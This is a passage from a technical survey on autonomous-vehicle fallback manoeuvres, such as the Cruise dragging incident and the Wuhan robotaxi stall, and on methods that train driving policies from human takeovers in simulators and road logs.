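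The best-known case of harm from a fallback manoeuvre happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then began to pull over. According to the California DMV's suspension order of 24 October, it travelled about 20 feet (6 m) and reached 7 mph (11 km/h) before stopping again.

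That November, Cruise explained the second movement in its recall report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and was programmed to respond by moving the car out of traffic. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after such a crash. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, so the later documents are the better record.

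Clearing the lane is usually sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car can cause another crash. Here it was the worst available option, and the car did it because of a perception error. A monitor that checked only for obstacles around the car would not have prevented the manoeuvre, since the person was under the car.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis run by Baidu's subsidiary Apollo Go stopped on roads across Wuhan. Traffic police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., according to a police statement reported by Zhang (2026) in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. The police gave a system failure as the preliminary cause and said that nobody was hurt. At least 100 vehicles were involved, according to a traffic officer's video cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan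 caused by 'system failure', police say*.

The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger who saw an on-screen message that staff should arrive in five minutes. Nobody came, and the passenger got out alone. Others were afraid to open the door because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Local media reported that some waited nearly two hours. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) also mentions minor collisions.

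*System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the exact cause was still under investigation on 3 April and that Apollo Go had made no formal public statement. A commentary published in July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also reports several rear-end crashes. Its explanation is not an official finding, but if it is right, every car stopped as its designers intended.

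The fault also affected many cars at once, and a plan made for single breakdowns fails in that case. Suppose an operator has ten recovery crews and each needs 20 minutes per car. One stranded car gets help quickly, but if 100 are stranded, the last ten wait three hours for a crew.

China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles after the outage, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). By 23 July the authorities were allowing robotaxis again, San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported.

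### Where should the car stop?

Zheng and colleagues define a fail-safe manoeuvre as valid if the vehicle stays safe until it reaches the minimal risk condition and can then remain there safely. The Cruise car failed the first requirement when it moved with a person underneath, and the cars in the middle lane in Wuhan failed the second. A driver approaching one of those cars at 80 km/h, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², needs 74 m to stop, and on some bends drivers can't see that far ahead.

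Neither "stop at once" nor "pull over" works as a fixed rule, because the Cruise car should have stayed where it was and the Wuhan cars should have moved if they could. To choose between the two, the fallback controller needs information about what is under, beside and behind the car. The more information it needs, the more it depends on components that may have just failed.

| Fallback | What it needs | Main danger |
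|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Brakes | A crash from behind, or stranded passengers |
| Stop at the roadside | Also steering, the car's position and a view to the side | Hitting someone on the way |
| Drive slowly to a safer place | Nearly the whole driving system | The original fault causes another error |

The cameras, lidar and planner still work when a car loses its connection, so it could still attempt the second or third option. A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires the car to respond sensibly on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, according to 凤凰网.

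Losing the sensors is harder to handle. Zheng and colleagues describe a "blind safe stop" by Jonasson and colleagues (2020), which steers the car using only wheel speeds and the steering angle after a power failure cuts off all external positioning. Stopping from 20 m/s with gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes ten seconds and 100 m. During the stop, the car can follow the road using stored data, but it cannot detect a cyclist who has moved onto the shoulder since its sensors failed.

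## Training a policy while a person can take over

A fallback controller can prevent a crash, but it leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy may make the same mistake on the next drive. When a person takes over during training, the correction prevents the crash and also gives the policy a better action to learn from. The methods in this section all use the same switch to decide what the car does:

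executed action = I · a_h + (1 − I) · a_p

Here a_h is the person's action, a_p is the policy's, and I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Unlike a safety filter, this switch needs no model of the traffic, but it can't guarantee safety because it works only if the person reacts correctly and in time.

The software has to detect when a takeover starts and ends. In the simulator that Wu and colleagues used, a takeover starts when the person turns the steering wheel by more than five degrees and ends when the wheel has been still for 0.2 seconds. Someone who holds the wheel steady through a bend would therefore give control back to the policy, perhaps without meaning to.

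### Errors that compound

Small errors accumulate when a policy imitates recorded driving. As a rough example, suppose a policy chooses a wrong action on one step in 1,000 in familiar situations, and a drive lasts 100 seconds at ten steps per second, or 1,000 steps. If the policy recovers from each error at once, it gets one step wrong on average. If the first error takes the car into unfamiliar situations where every later step is also wrong, the average is about 370.

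Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) in 2011 to solve this problem. The policy drives, an expert supplies the correct actions for the situations it reaches, and the policy trains again on the old and new data together. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's errors lead to. But the policy may be steering while the expert only records the correct action, so the car can still crash.

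HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of DAgger from 2019, lets the expert decide when to take the wheel and bring the car back to safety. The policy then learns to imitate what the expert did during the takeover. It learns nothing from the stretches it drove alone, and the method does nothing to discourage takeovers.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, tested HG-DAgger in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator. The policy reached its destination in 4% of test drives. Intervention weighted regression, a related method that gives takeovers extra weight, succeeded in 64%. According to the researchers, the few important corrections have too little influence without the extra weight.

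### Combining takeovers with a reward

Hug-DRL, the method of Wu and colleagues, keeps a hand-written reward and adds takeovers to it. It builds on TD3, which trains an actor (the policy) and a critic (a network that estimates Q). During a takeover, the critic learns the value of the person's action, because that is the action the car executed. The actor's loss also gets a new term:

actor loss = −Q(s, π(s)) + ω · (a_h − π(s))²

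The first term moves the policy towards actions with a high estimated value, and the second moves it towards the person's action. Without the second term, the critic may learn that the person's action was better while the policy stays close to its old choice. This happened when the researchers fine-tuned pre-trained policies. After the people stopped helping, a method that changed only the critic averaged a reward of 0.19, compared with 0.92 for Hug-DRL.

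The weight ω depends on how much better the person's action appears to be:

ω = λᵏ · (max(exp(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, π(s))), 1) − 1)

Here k is the number of the training drive and λ is slightly below 1. If the critic's estimate is 0.5 higher for the person's action than for the policy's own, ω starts at 0.65. With λ = 0.99, the same difference gives an ω of 0.24 after 100 drives, so the policy relies less on people as it improves. If the estimate is lower for the person's action, ω is zero and the policy doesn't copy the correction. This protects the policy from clumsy steering, but the critic is still learning and may undervalue a good correction.

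Forty people took part in the experiments, ten of them in the main comparison. The task was to overtake vehicles and avoid pedestrians on a simulated two-lane road, and participants controlled only the steering. In new scenarios, the policy trained with Hug-DRL completed every test drive, while DAgger and TD3 without human help each completed 84.6%. These percentages are consistent with 26 test drives per policy, so one failure would change a result by almost four points.

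Two simpler ways of using takeovers did worse than TD3 alone, at 76.9% and 65.3%. Wu and colleagues suggest that some undesirable human actions disrupted training. Human help can therefore make a policy worse if the algorithm treats every correction as equally good.

### Learning without a reward

Li, Peng and Zhou's method, HACO, has no hand-written reward. It estimates a proxy value for each action using only the takeovers. When a person overrules the policy, training raises the value of the person's action and lowers the value of the overruled one. When the person doesn't intervene, training favors varied actions so that the policy explores what the person will tolerate.

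HACO also penalises takeovers. In a run without this penalty, the policy drove straight towards the edge of the road. Takeovers had made such situations look valuable, because a person always stepped in and drove well. No drive succeeded in the tests, where nobody stepped in.

A fixed penalty for every takeover also failed. People often react late, and by then the policy may already be correcting its mistake, so the penalty falls on a good action. The policy trained this way learned to stay parked. HACO therefore applies its penalty only at the first step of a takeover, and bases it on the angle between the two actions:

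takeover cost = 1 − cos(angle between a_p and a_h)

In the lane change from the first section, suppose the policy starts to pull out in front of the faster car, and the person steers back and brakes. Each action consists of steering and acceleration, both on a scale from −1 to 1, with positive steering to the left. If the policy chose (0.3, 0.2) and the person chose (−0.2, −0.4), the cost is 1.87, close to the maximum of 2. If the person reacts late and takes the same action after the policy has already switched to (−0.1, −0.3), the cost is only 0.01.

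The angle between the two actions doesn't measure how strong they are. If a child runs into the road and the policy brakes at 0.1 while the person brakes at 1, both actions point in the same direction and the takeover penalty is zero. Braking too weakly is one of the most dangerous mistakes a policy can make, and here only the value update favours braking harder.

### One takeover as +1 and −1

Peng and colleagues introduced proxy value propagation in 2023. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as replacing HACO's relative comparison with fixed targets, +1 for the person's action and −1 for the overruled action.

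Suppose that before the takeover in the lane change, the estimated value is 0.3 for pulling out and 0.1 for steering back, so the policy pulls out. If one update moves each estimate a tenth of the way to its label, they become:

pulling out: 0.3 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.3) = 0.17

steering back: 0.1 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19

The order has reversed after a single update, and the policy now shifts towards steering back. A real network changes less predictably because each update also affects its estimates for other situations.

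Temporal-difference learning then spreads the labels to earlier steps, so the policy can also learn about the moments before the takeover, which the person never labelled. It sets the value of each step to γ times the value of the next, with no reward added. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, a value of −1 at the takeover becomes −0.90 one second earlier and −0.61 five seconds earlier, as long as the policy would still pull out. Once the policy would steer back instead, these values become +0.90 and +0.61.

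Li, Wang and colleagues propose H-DSAC, which estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each value instead of a single number. Training still pulls the mean for the person's action towards +1 and the mean for the overruled action towards −1. The published gradient for the −1 label uses the distance to +1, which appears to be a misprint.

### Two hours on campus roads

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained a vehicle on the roads of Tianjin University, with a driver ready to take over. The policy started untrained and chose ten actions per second for 100,000 steps. The paper gives the duration as about two hours, but 100,000 steps at that rate take about 2 hours and 47 minutes.

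For the first 10,000 steps, or 17 minutes, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and needed frequent takeovers. Takeovers became rarer until about step 50,000, then rose again when the researchers added more complex situations with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the training route without help. In tests it also drove a second route, where it avoided an obstacle and crossed a busy junction.

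This shows that a policy can learn a short route on a real vehicle in an afternoon. It provides little evidence about safety, because the paper reports no success rate, collision count or number of drivers for the road test. While the policy was behaving randomly, safety depended on the driver's reactions.

### Considering the traffic behind

A person may correct a policy by braking hard, which is safe for the car but disturbs the vehicles behind it. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, added a cost for this to a method otherwise close to HACO. The software predicts the average speed of the following vehicles, assuming that the car repeats its current action for a short time and that the others react according to a standard car-following model. The cost is:

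disturbance cost = 1 − exp(−(predicted speed − current speed))

As printed, the formula gives a negative cost when the following traffic slows down, which would reward the behaviour it is meant to prevent. If the software instead uses the size of the speed change, a change of 0.5 m/s gives a cost of 0.39.

In the paper's comparison, the disturbance rate was 0.0023 with HAIM-DRL and 0.038 with HACO. Success rates and collisions were almost the same, so the extra penalty made the driving smoother for others but not measurably safer.

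### Extending a takeover into the future

A policy that is about to make a mistake would probably repeat it over the next few steps. If a person takes over first, the car never reaches the states where that would happen, so the policy gets no corrections for them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes a way to fill in the missing corrections. The method predicts where the car would go if it kept repeating the overruled action, then assumes that the person would prefer the same correction in each of the first L predicted states.

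For each state, the training data contain the preferred action and the rejected one, and the policy minimises:

loss = −log σ(β · [log π(a_h|s) − log π(a_p|s)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A separate imitation term trains the policy to copy the person's actions in the states where they took over.

With L = 4, the lane change takeover gives five comparisons per step, one for the current state and four for the next 0.4 seconds. At 25 m/s, these cover 10 m of road. If the policy is 20 times as likely to pull out as to steer back in each of these states, the loss per state is 0.85 with the paper's β of 0.1. If training reverses the ratio, the loss falls to 0.55, and one correction has changed the policy along the whole 10 m.

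The person's correction may be wrong for a later state. A gentle turn of the wheel may be enough now, but if the car drifts left for another second, it might need a sharper turn or harder braking. A longer forecast covers more of the dangerous states but labels them less accurately. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's performance that accounts for both effects. In their driving tests, L = 4 worked best.

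The researchers also show the forecast to the person as a line of dots on the screen, so they can take over before the danger is immediate. Success fell only from 81% to 78% with a crude forecast that moved only the car and treated all other traffic as stationary.

### What the experiments measured

The table gives the main simulator results. All the methods except Hug-DRL used MetaDrive, and the figures for proxy value propagation come from tests by Li, Wang and colleagues.

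| Method | Teacher | Steps driven by teacher | Success | Collisions in training | Collisions per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | 10 people in the main comparison | About 15% | 100% | Not given | A collision ends the drive |
| HACO | One person per run, three runs | 8,316 of 30,000 | 83% | 30 | 0.79 |
| HAIM-DRL | One experienced driver, three runs | 7,759 of 30,000 | 85% | 30 | 0.76 |
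| Proxy value propagation | People, number not given | 15,700 of 50,000 | 80% | 34 | 0.65 |
| H-DSAC | People, number not given | 14,800 of 50,000 | 83% | 32 | 0.31 |
| Predictive preference learning | Five students | 2,900 of 10,000 | 76% | Not given | Not given |
| Predictive preference learning | Scripted expert | 1,200 of 6,000 | 80% | Not given | Not given |

In MetaDrive, success means only that the car reached its destination. A collision apparently does not always end the drive, because the human demonstrations in H-DSAC's comparison succeeded 97% of the time but averaged 0.39 collisions. A policy with 83% success and 0.79 collisions per drive is therefore far from safe.

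The clearest benefit of human takeovers is safer and faster training. In the HACO study, SAC trained without human help and ended up about as successful and as safe as HACO, with 82% success and 0.73 collisions per drive. But SAC needed a million steps and had about 2,760 collisions during training, while HACO needed 30,000 steps and had 30 collisions, almost 99% fewer.

H-DSAC had fewer collisions in testing, but part of that improvement may come from its underlying algorithm. Without any human help, that algorithm had 0.47 collisions per test drive, fewer than proxy value propagation had with human help.

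HACO's results were similar in a second simulator, CARLA. It matched PPO's success rate, which was only 35%, after 8,000 training steps instead of 500,000. Its safety cost was about a seventh of PPO's.

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the training budgets and road scenes differ. HG-DAgger succeeded in 4% of drives in the HACO study and 30% in H-DSAC's comparison. HACO succeeded in 83% after 30,000 steps, but only 11% when Cai and colleagues limited it to 10,000. These figures show how quickly each method learns under particular conditions, not how well it could perform with more training.

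Cai and colleagues tested the same methods with human and scripted experts. The scripted expert was a neural network trained for 20 million steps. It took over whenever the one-second forecast showed a crash, the car leaving the road or a very low speed. People were better drivers, with 95% success compared with 83% for the scripted expert, yet every method did worse when trained with them. Proxy value propagation reached 56% with the scripted expert and 46% with people, and HACO reached 36% and 11%.

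One explanation is that the script takes over by the same rule every time, while people are less consistent. Another is that a network's driving is easier for another network to copy. Plain imitation involves no takeovers but showed the same pattern (12% with the script's driving and 0% with people's), so the timing of takeovers can't be the whole reason. Either way, results with a scripted expert probably overstate how well a method will work with people.

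### Does no takeover mean approval?

These methods depend on which actions the person leaves alone as well as which ones they correct. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the policy's action is compatible with human wishes if the expert doesn't intervene. Reward-free methods don't label such actions +1, but intervention is their only direct source of negative feedback. HACO doesn't record collisions in its training data, so if the policy hits a traffic cone and the person does nothing, the data contain no sign that anything went wrong.

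A supervisor's occasional inattention may do little harm. If a supervisor overlooks one unsafe action in ten at random and the policy makes the same mistake five times, the chance that all five go uncorrected is one in 100,000. Mistakes that the supervisor misses every time, such as passing too close to a cyclist who is hidden on the simulator screen, are more dangerous because more training with the same supervisor does not correct them.

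Lapses of attention last longer than one step. Huang and colleagues derive a limit on the risk during training by assuming that the expert has only a small probability of missing an unsafe action at each step, but an expert who looks away for two seconds misses 20 steps in a row. As the policy improves, the expert also has less to correct and less reason to keep watching. Supervisors of vehicles in service have the same problem.

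Late reactions cause a different error. If a policy acts ten times a second and a person takes one second to respond, the ten actions before the takeover count as acceptable, even though they include the mistake. HACO's angle-based cost avoids penalizing an action that wasn't at fault when the person takes over, but it doesn't identify the earlier mistake. Temporal-difference learning can carry a negative value back to the mistake, but also to harmless actions taken just before the takeover.

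A takeover doesn't always mean that the policy was unsafe. Cai and colleagues told participants to take over if the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted, and to guide the car towards their own preferences once it was driving safely. A cautious person might brake for a gap that another would accept, and the policy would receive the same kind of label as it would for a near miss.

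HACO's policies learned to drive slowly and often give way at junctions, because during training people usually rescued the car by slowing down. HACO's success rate fell from 83% to 40% when a participant took over less often but for longer, although the researchers tried this only once.

Huang and colleagues reply that differences between teachers need not matter, just as pupils of different driving instructors all learn to drive safely. But they tested their method with one driver, who had seven years of experience, so their results can't show whether other teachers would produce an equally good policy.

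Wu and colleagues compared people who had practised in the simulator with people who had not. They found no significant difference and concluded that their method doesn't need skilled teachers. The average training reward was −0.21 with practised people and −0.48 with the others, with a reported p-value of 0.11. That p-value is hard to reconcile with the published standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17. If these describe the spread across ten people per group, a gap that large would normally be clearly significant. The experiment therefore only weakly supports using unpractised teachers.

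### Learning from imperfect teachers

One remedy is to keep a source of feedback that doesn't depend on the person. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, participants supervised only 30 of every 100 training drives. Their monitors were off for the other 70, so the absence of takeovers then could not mean approval. The training reward still didn't differ significantly from that with continuous supervision, and participants found the work less tiring. Hug-DRL could use the unsupervised drives because its hand-written reward still penalised failures, whereas a reward-free method would have treated those failures as acceptable.

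This remedy requires someone to write the reward, with all the difficulties described earlier. A compromise would be to keep human preferences for most of the driving and add penalties only for events that software can detect reliably, such as collisions or leaving the road. Methods that add a rule-based safety floor go further by limiting the actions themselves.

Hug-DRL's weight ω deals with poor corrections but has no effect when the person fails to correct something. The forecast in predictive preference learning helps with late reactions, though in the published algorithm the person decides only once per second whether to take over. Cai and colleagues also added random errors to the forecast, and their method still outperformed the alternatives at driving when the errors were up to a quarter of the size of the predicted state. They did not alter the person's corrections in that test,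 and they acknowledge that their method assumes an expert who always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately.

Other methods request a takeover, so the person doesn't have to notice every problem. Ensemble-DAgger does this when the policy is uncertain, and Thrifty-DAgger also takes into account how risky the situation is. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, with people as teachers, the two methods succeeded in 36% and 45% of drives, about as well as proxy value propagation, and needed fewer human steps. Their weakness is that the policy can be confident but wrong. If it fails to detect a cyclist and classifies the lane as clear with high confidence, there is no takeover request, and a person who expects one may not be watching.

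## Learning from takeovers recorded on the road

The methods in the previous section need a person to supervise the policy while it learns. Developers can also use takeovers from vehicles already in use to retrain the driving model offline and update the fleet. They record each takeover, work out why the driver stepped in and turn the recording into training examples. After retraining the model, they test it in closed loop, where its own actions determine what it encounters next.

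### What the log contains

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng et al., 2026) describes logs from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each takeover triggers a recording that runs from 30 seconds before it to 30 seconds after. The log contains the sensor data, the model's planned trajectories and the driver's response. Ten times a second, the model plans 32 possible six-second trajectories, and the car starts to follow the highest-scoring one.

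The researchers removed recordings with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, which left 11,162 takeovers. In the raw logs, 35.8% of the problems involved navigation (such as a missed right turn), 33.5% involved lane changes and 22.3% involved obstacle avoidance.

A log should record separately when the driver first acts and when the system switches off. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers using level 2 assistance. In the subset they analysed, 65.6% of the drivers who braked or steered did so before the system switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, but pressing the accelerator overrides some systems without switching them off. The log should also record when the driver hands control back, because otherwise the system's later driving could be treated as the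 driver's in training.

### Why did the driver step in?

Many takeovers don't correct a mistake. Wang and Zhou checked the video and signals and kept 6,206 of their takeovers, or 38%. They removed unclear cases and those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. The share kept would differ for a robotaxi, which is supposed to handle red lights itself.

*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this decision. Its software learns how other road users behaved during the policy's training and predicts where each one could be a second later. If a road user's actual position had a predicted probability below 0.01%, the software treats that behaviour as unfamiliar to the policy. It searches the part of the recording before the takeover for the earliest unfamiliar behaviour and treats that as the start of the cause. If it finds none, it classifies the takeover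 as casual and discards it.

The software correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 casual cases and in 94.7% of 600 cases where the policy was not at fault. But the casual cases were frames of normal driving in which nobody had taken over, and the other 600 came from a simulator in which a program stopped for litter on the road. The results show that the software rarely raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic, but they don't show whether it can recognise an impatient driver. The software also looks for causes only in the behaviour of other road users, so it would probably discard a takeover as casual if the car missed a turn in light traffic. Navigation was the largest category in Ren and colleagues' logs.

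Some takeovers reveal a perception error. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 cases in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In 97 of them, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. If developers retrain only the planner on such a case, it may learn to brake when the lane appears empty in its input.

### Preferring the person's trajectory

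The simplest way to use a correction is to imitate it, but this ignores what the vehicle was about to do. Preference optimisation uses both. It applies the loss from predictive preference learning to whole trajectories, with the person's trajectory τ_h preferred to the vehicle's τ_v, and adds a margin m:

loss = −log σ(β · [log π(τ_h|s) − log π(τ_v|s)] − m)

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) sets both β and m to 0.1. With these values, the loss is 0.91 when the model assigns its own trajectory 20 times the probability of the person's, 0.74 when it assigns both the same probability, and 0.60 when it assigns the person's trajectory 20 times the probability of its own.

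The method never reaches the last case, because the rejected trajectory is always the one the model currently ranks highest. Once the correction ranks highest, the two trajectories are identical and comparing them no longer changes the model. The method trains the model to rank the correction first, but does not enforce any particular margin.

Liu and colleagues had no recordings of real takeovers, so they replaced the person with a rule-based program that had perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic. The program took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed too much from the model's. The researchers trained the model both to choose from 4,096 fixed trajectories and to produce steering, throttle and brake commands directly.

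The researchers tested the model on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes in CARLA. A drive succeeds if the car finishes on time without breaking any rules. The original model succeeded on 25.4% of routes. One round of imitation raised this to 29.8%, preference optimisation alone to 33.2%, and imitation followed by preference optimisation to 34.9%. They explain that imitation makes good actions more likely but does not suppress bad ones, while preference optimisation works poorly if the model can't yet handle the situation at all. With new takeovers in each round, the success rate reached 40.8% after four rounds and then stopped improving.

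### The correction comes after the mistake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary queue. If it starts braking 80 m away, it can stop at a gentle 2.5 m/s². Instead, the policy holds its speed, and two seconds later, at 40 m, the driver takes over and has to brake at 5 m/s². A model that imitates this recording learns to hold speed until 40 m and then brake hard, rather than to start braking at 80 m.

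Real takeovers show the same delay. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still approaching the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest value in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The most dangerous moment often comes after the driver has taken over, so the log of a good correction can still include a near miss.

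Zhou and colleagues tested how much the simulation's starting point matters. They analysed 2,843 takeovers from robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt two kinds of dangerous situation in CARLA, with 100 cases of each. In one, a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road, and in the other an overtaking car cuts in sharply. They retrained a policy on about 5% of the cases. When the simulation started at the moment of the takeover, the policy hardly improved.

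The policy passed 82% of the pedestrian and cyclist tests and 81% of the cut-in tests when its training started from the cause the software had identified. A policy trained on plain replays passed 55% and 58%, respectively. With randomly chosen starting points, the policy passed only about half of the tests, and it got stuck in 39% of the pedestrian and cyclist tests. Starting as early as possible did not give the best results either.

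#### Warnings for the last second

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, extend training to the second before the takeover. They use the same rule-based expert as Liu and colleagues, but their model is SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that writes a short description of its planned action before it outputs a trajectory. The expert was not driving during that second, so there is no correct trajectory to copy. They train the model's language instead, using labels that might, for example, be instructions to stop now to avoid a collision. They rely on the link between the model's words and actions to make it brake earlier.

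The model then trains by reinforcement learning in a simplified reconstruction of each takeover. It tries eight responses, and the software simulates two seconds of driving for each one. The reward falls with distance from the expert's path, and a collision lowers it by a further 30. Training then makes responses that score above the average of the eight more likely.

In the first round, adding takeover data raised success on Bench2Drive from 64.8% to 68.5%, and the later steps in that round hardly changed it. The warnings mainly affected the safety margin, raising the average time to collision from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds. After three rounds, success reached 73.7%, but the average time to collision was no better than after the first. This average covers all road users within 100 m ahead that the car is approaching, so it shows a general increase in caution but is a poor measure of the few most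 dangerous moments.

#### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues use real takeovers and shift the driver's recorded manoeuvre earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. In the example with the queue, a two-second shift means the car starts braking at 80 m. But it still brakes as hard as the driver did, so it stops 40 m short of the queue. Shifting the steering can be worse, because the bend or junction stays in the same place. In two of the four cases they illustrate, some shifted paths left the drivable area.

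The method therefore adds alternatives. It takes the model's 32 planned trajectories and makes three randomly stretched or shrunken copies of each. With the five shifted corrections and the recorded trajectory, this gives 134 candidates, which a separate network learns to score. For normal driving, the network learns to prefer the candidate closest to what the car actually did. In the last six seconds before a takeover, this goal counts for only a tenth as much, and training adds another loss:

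loss = log(1 + exp(score of recorded trajectory − average score of alternatives))

This lowers the score of the recorded trajectory without treating any particular alternative as better. The signal is imprecise because the loss also penalizes a six-second trajectory that starts just before the takeover, even though the person drove almost all of it.

If a candidate scored clearly higher than the recorded trajectory, it became the new training target. This happened for about 34% of the pre-takeover examples. The researchers then retrained only the part of the model that plans and selects trajectories. When they removed the restrictions on replacement, about 78% of targets changed and the model drove slightly worse.

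The researchers tested the models on scenes rebuilt from takeovers kept out of training. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of 587 scenes, direct imitation of the logs raised this to 75.3%, and the full method reached 81.6%. In a separate comparison, the success rate was 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds and 81.5% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. This suggests that many corrections need to start at least two seconds earlier, although if each setting was trained only once, the results would be weak evidence for an exact figure.

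### How the three methods compare

| | Liu and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of takeovers | Rule-based expert in CARLA | The same expert | Drivers and safety testers on real roads |
| Model | End-to-end model with cameras | Vision-language-action model with one camera | End-to-end model with cameras and lidar |
| Training | Imitation, then preference optimisation | Imitation with language labels, then reinforcement learning | Scoring of candidates, then imitation of the new targets |
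| How the lesson moves earlier | The expert takes over when it predicts a collision | Warnings for the second before the takeover | Corrections start up to 2.5 seconds earlier |
| Test | Bench2Drive | Bench2Drive | 587 reconstructed scenes |
| Success before and after | 25.4% → 40.8% | 64.8% → 73.7% | 70.9% → 81.6% |

The size of the gains doesn't show which method is best, because the starting models differ so much. SimLingo did better before any takeover training than Liu and colleagues' model did after it. The rule-based expert succeeded on 83.5% of the Bench2Drive routes, using information that no camera could provide. Gao and colleagues suggest this advantage limits how much their model can learn from the expert.

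The reconstructed scenes are closer to real traffic, but some remain difficult. On unprotected left turns, the percentages correspond to an increase from 20 to 34 successes out of 47. When the car had to pass an obstacle while facing oncoming traffic, successes rose only from 20 to 25 out of 49.

### What would have happened without the takeover?

Suppose the car is following a truck at a safe distance and the driver takes over to overtake it. Preference optimisation would treat overtaking as better than following, and with enough impatient drivers the model might learn to overtake sooner. Ren and colleagues keep the model's own plans among the candidates because they recognise that drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, but they still apply the same negative signal before every takeover in their data.

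The log can't show whether a takeover was necessary, because it doesn't record what would have happened without one. The rejected plan can't show this either, because the car replans every tenth of a second and might have abandoned a bad six-second plan almost immediately. Ren and colleagues therefore avoid treating unexecuted plans as mistakes. When they trained their scorer on explicit pairs instead, the success rate was 76.3%, compared with 81.4% for their method on the same scenes.

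Episodes without a takeover supply part of the missing information. Wang and Zhou compared 1,887 episodes in which a car was closing on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended with the driver taking over. They used a model of human braking to predict how fast the gap should be closing relative to its length. With a gap of 50 m, closing 0.5 m/s faster than predicted raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. But including this difference between actual and predicted closing made takeovers only slightly easier to predict, so it can't reliably separate necessary interventions from optional ones.

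The missing outcomes also affect world models, which learn to predict how a traffic scene will develop. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that drivers and safety operators resolve most conflicts before they escalate. Models trained on their recordings therefore have few examples of bad outcomes and fail systematically in dangerous situations. The paper proposes a world model that predicts normal and dangerous outcomes without favouring either. *World Engine* (2026) generates dangerous encounters from recorded scenes and trains the driving model on them.

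Simulation can estimate what would have happened under the rejected plan, but only if the simulated traffic reacts realistically. In both Ren and colleagues' tests and the recorded traffic that Pek and colleagues used, other vehicles can't react, so the vehicle behind may hit a car that brakes earlier than the original did.

### Have the gains appeared on real roads?

None of the three methods has a published road test that confirms its benchmark gains. Liu and colleagues simulated both the takeovers and the tests, as did Gao and colleagues. Ren and colleagues used real takeovers but tested their method only in reconstructed scenes.

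The closest road evidence is for the method described above, which doesn't learn from drivers' corrections. Its project page, OpenDriveLab's *World Engine*, reports a test on a Huawei production driving system in the AITO M9. Collisions in simulation fell by up to 45.5%, and the car then drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a disengagement. The drive shows that the model works on real roads, but it doesn't show an improvement, because a system that averaged one disengagement per 1,000 km would have an 82% chance of driving 200 km without one.

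Carmakers see takeovers as training material. Liu and colleagues, who include staff of the carmaker Changan, write that vehicles systematically record disengagements but academic researchers lack open data. *Improving While Deployed*, which also has a corresponding author at Changan, says that its method needs no manual labelling and that manufacturers could deliver the improved models over the air. Gao and colleagues include staff of Xiaomi's car division, but they chose a simulated expert for consistency and scale. As the first section described, Waymo trains on improved versions of flawed behaviour from the road.

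*DTCCL* (2025) describes similar work on buses, in which a system automatically records disengagements on real bus lines and uses them to retrain the planner. The approach suits buses because they repeat their routes and are likely to meet the same difficult junction again. In KrASIA's *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Pony.ai's chief technology officer argues more broadly that a simulated training world must itself be open to correction when it does not match reality.

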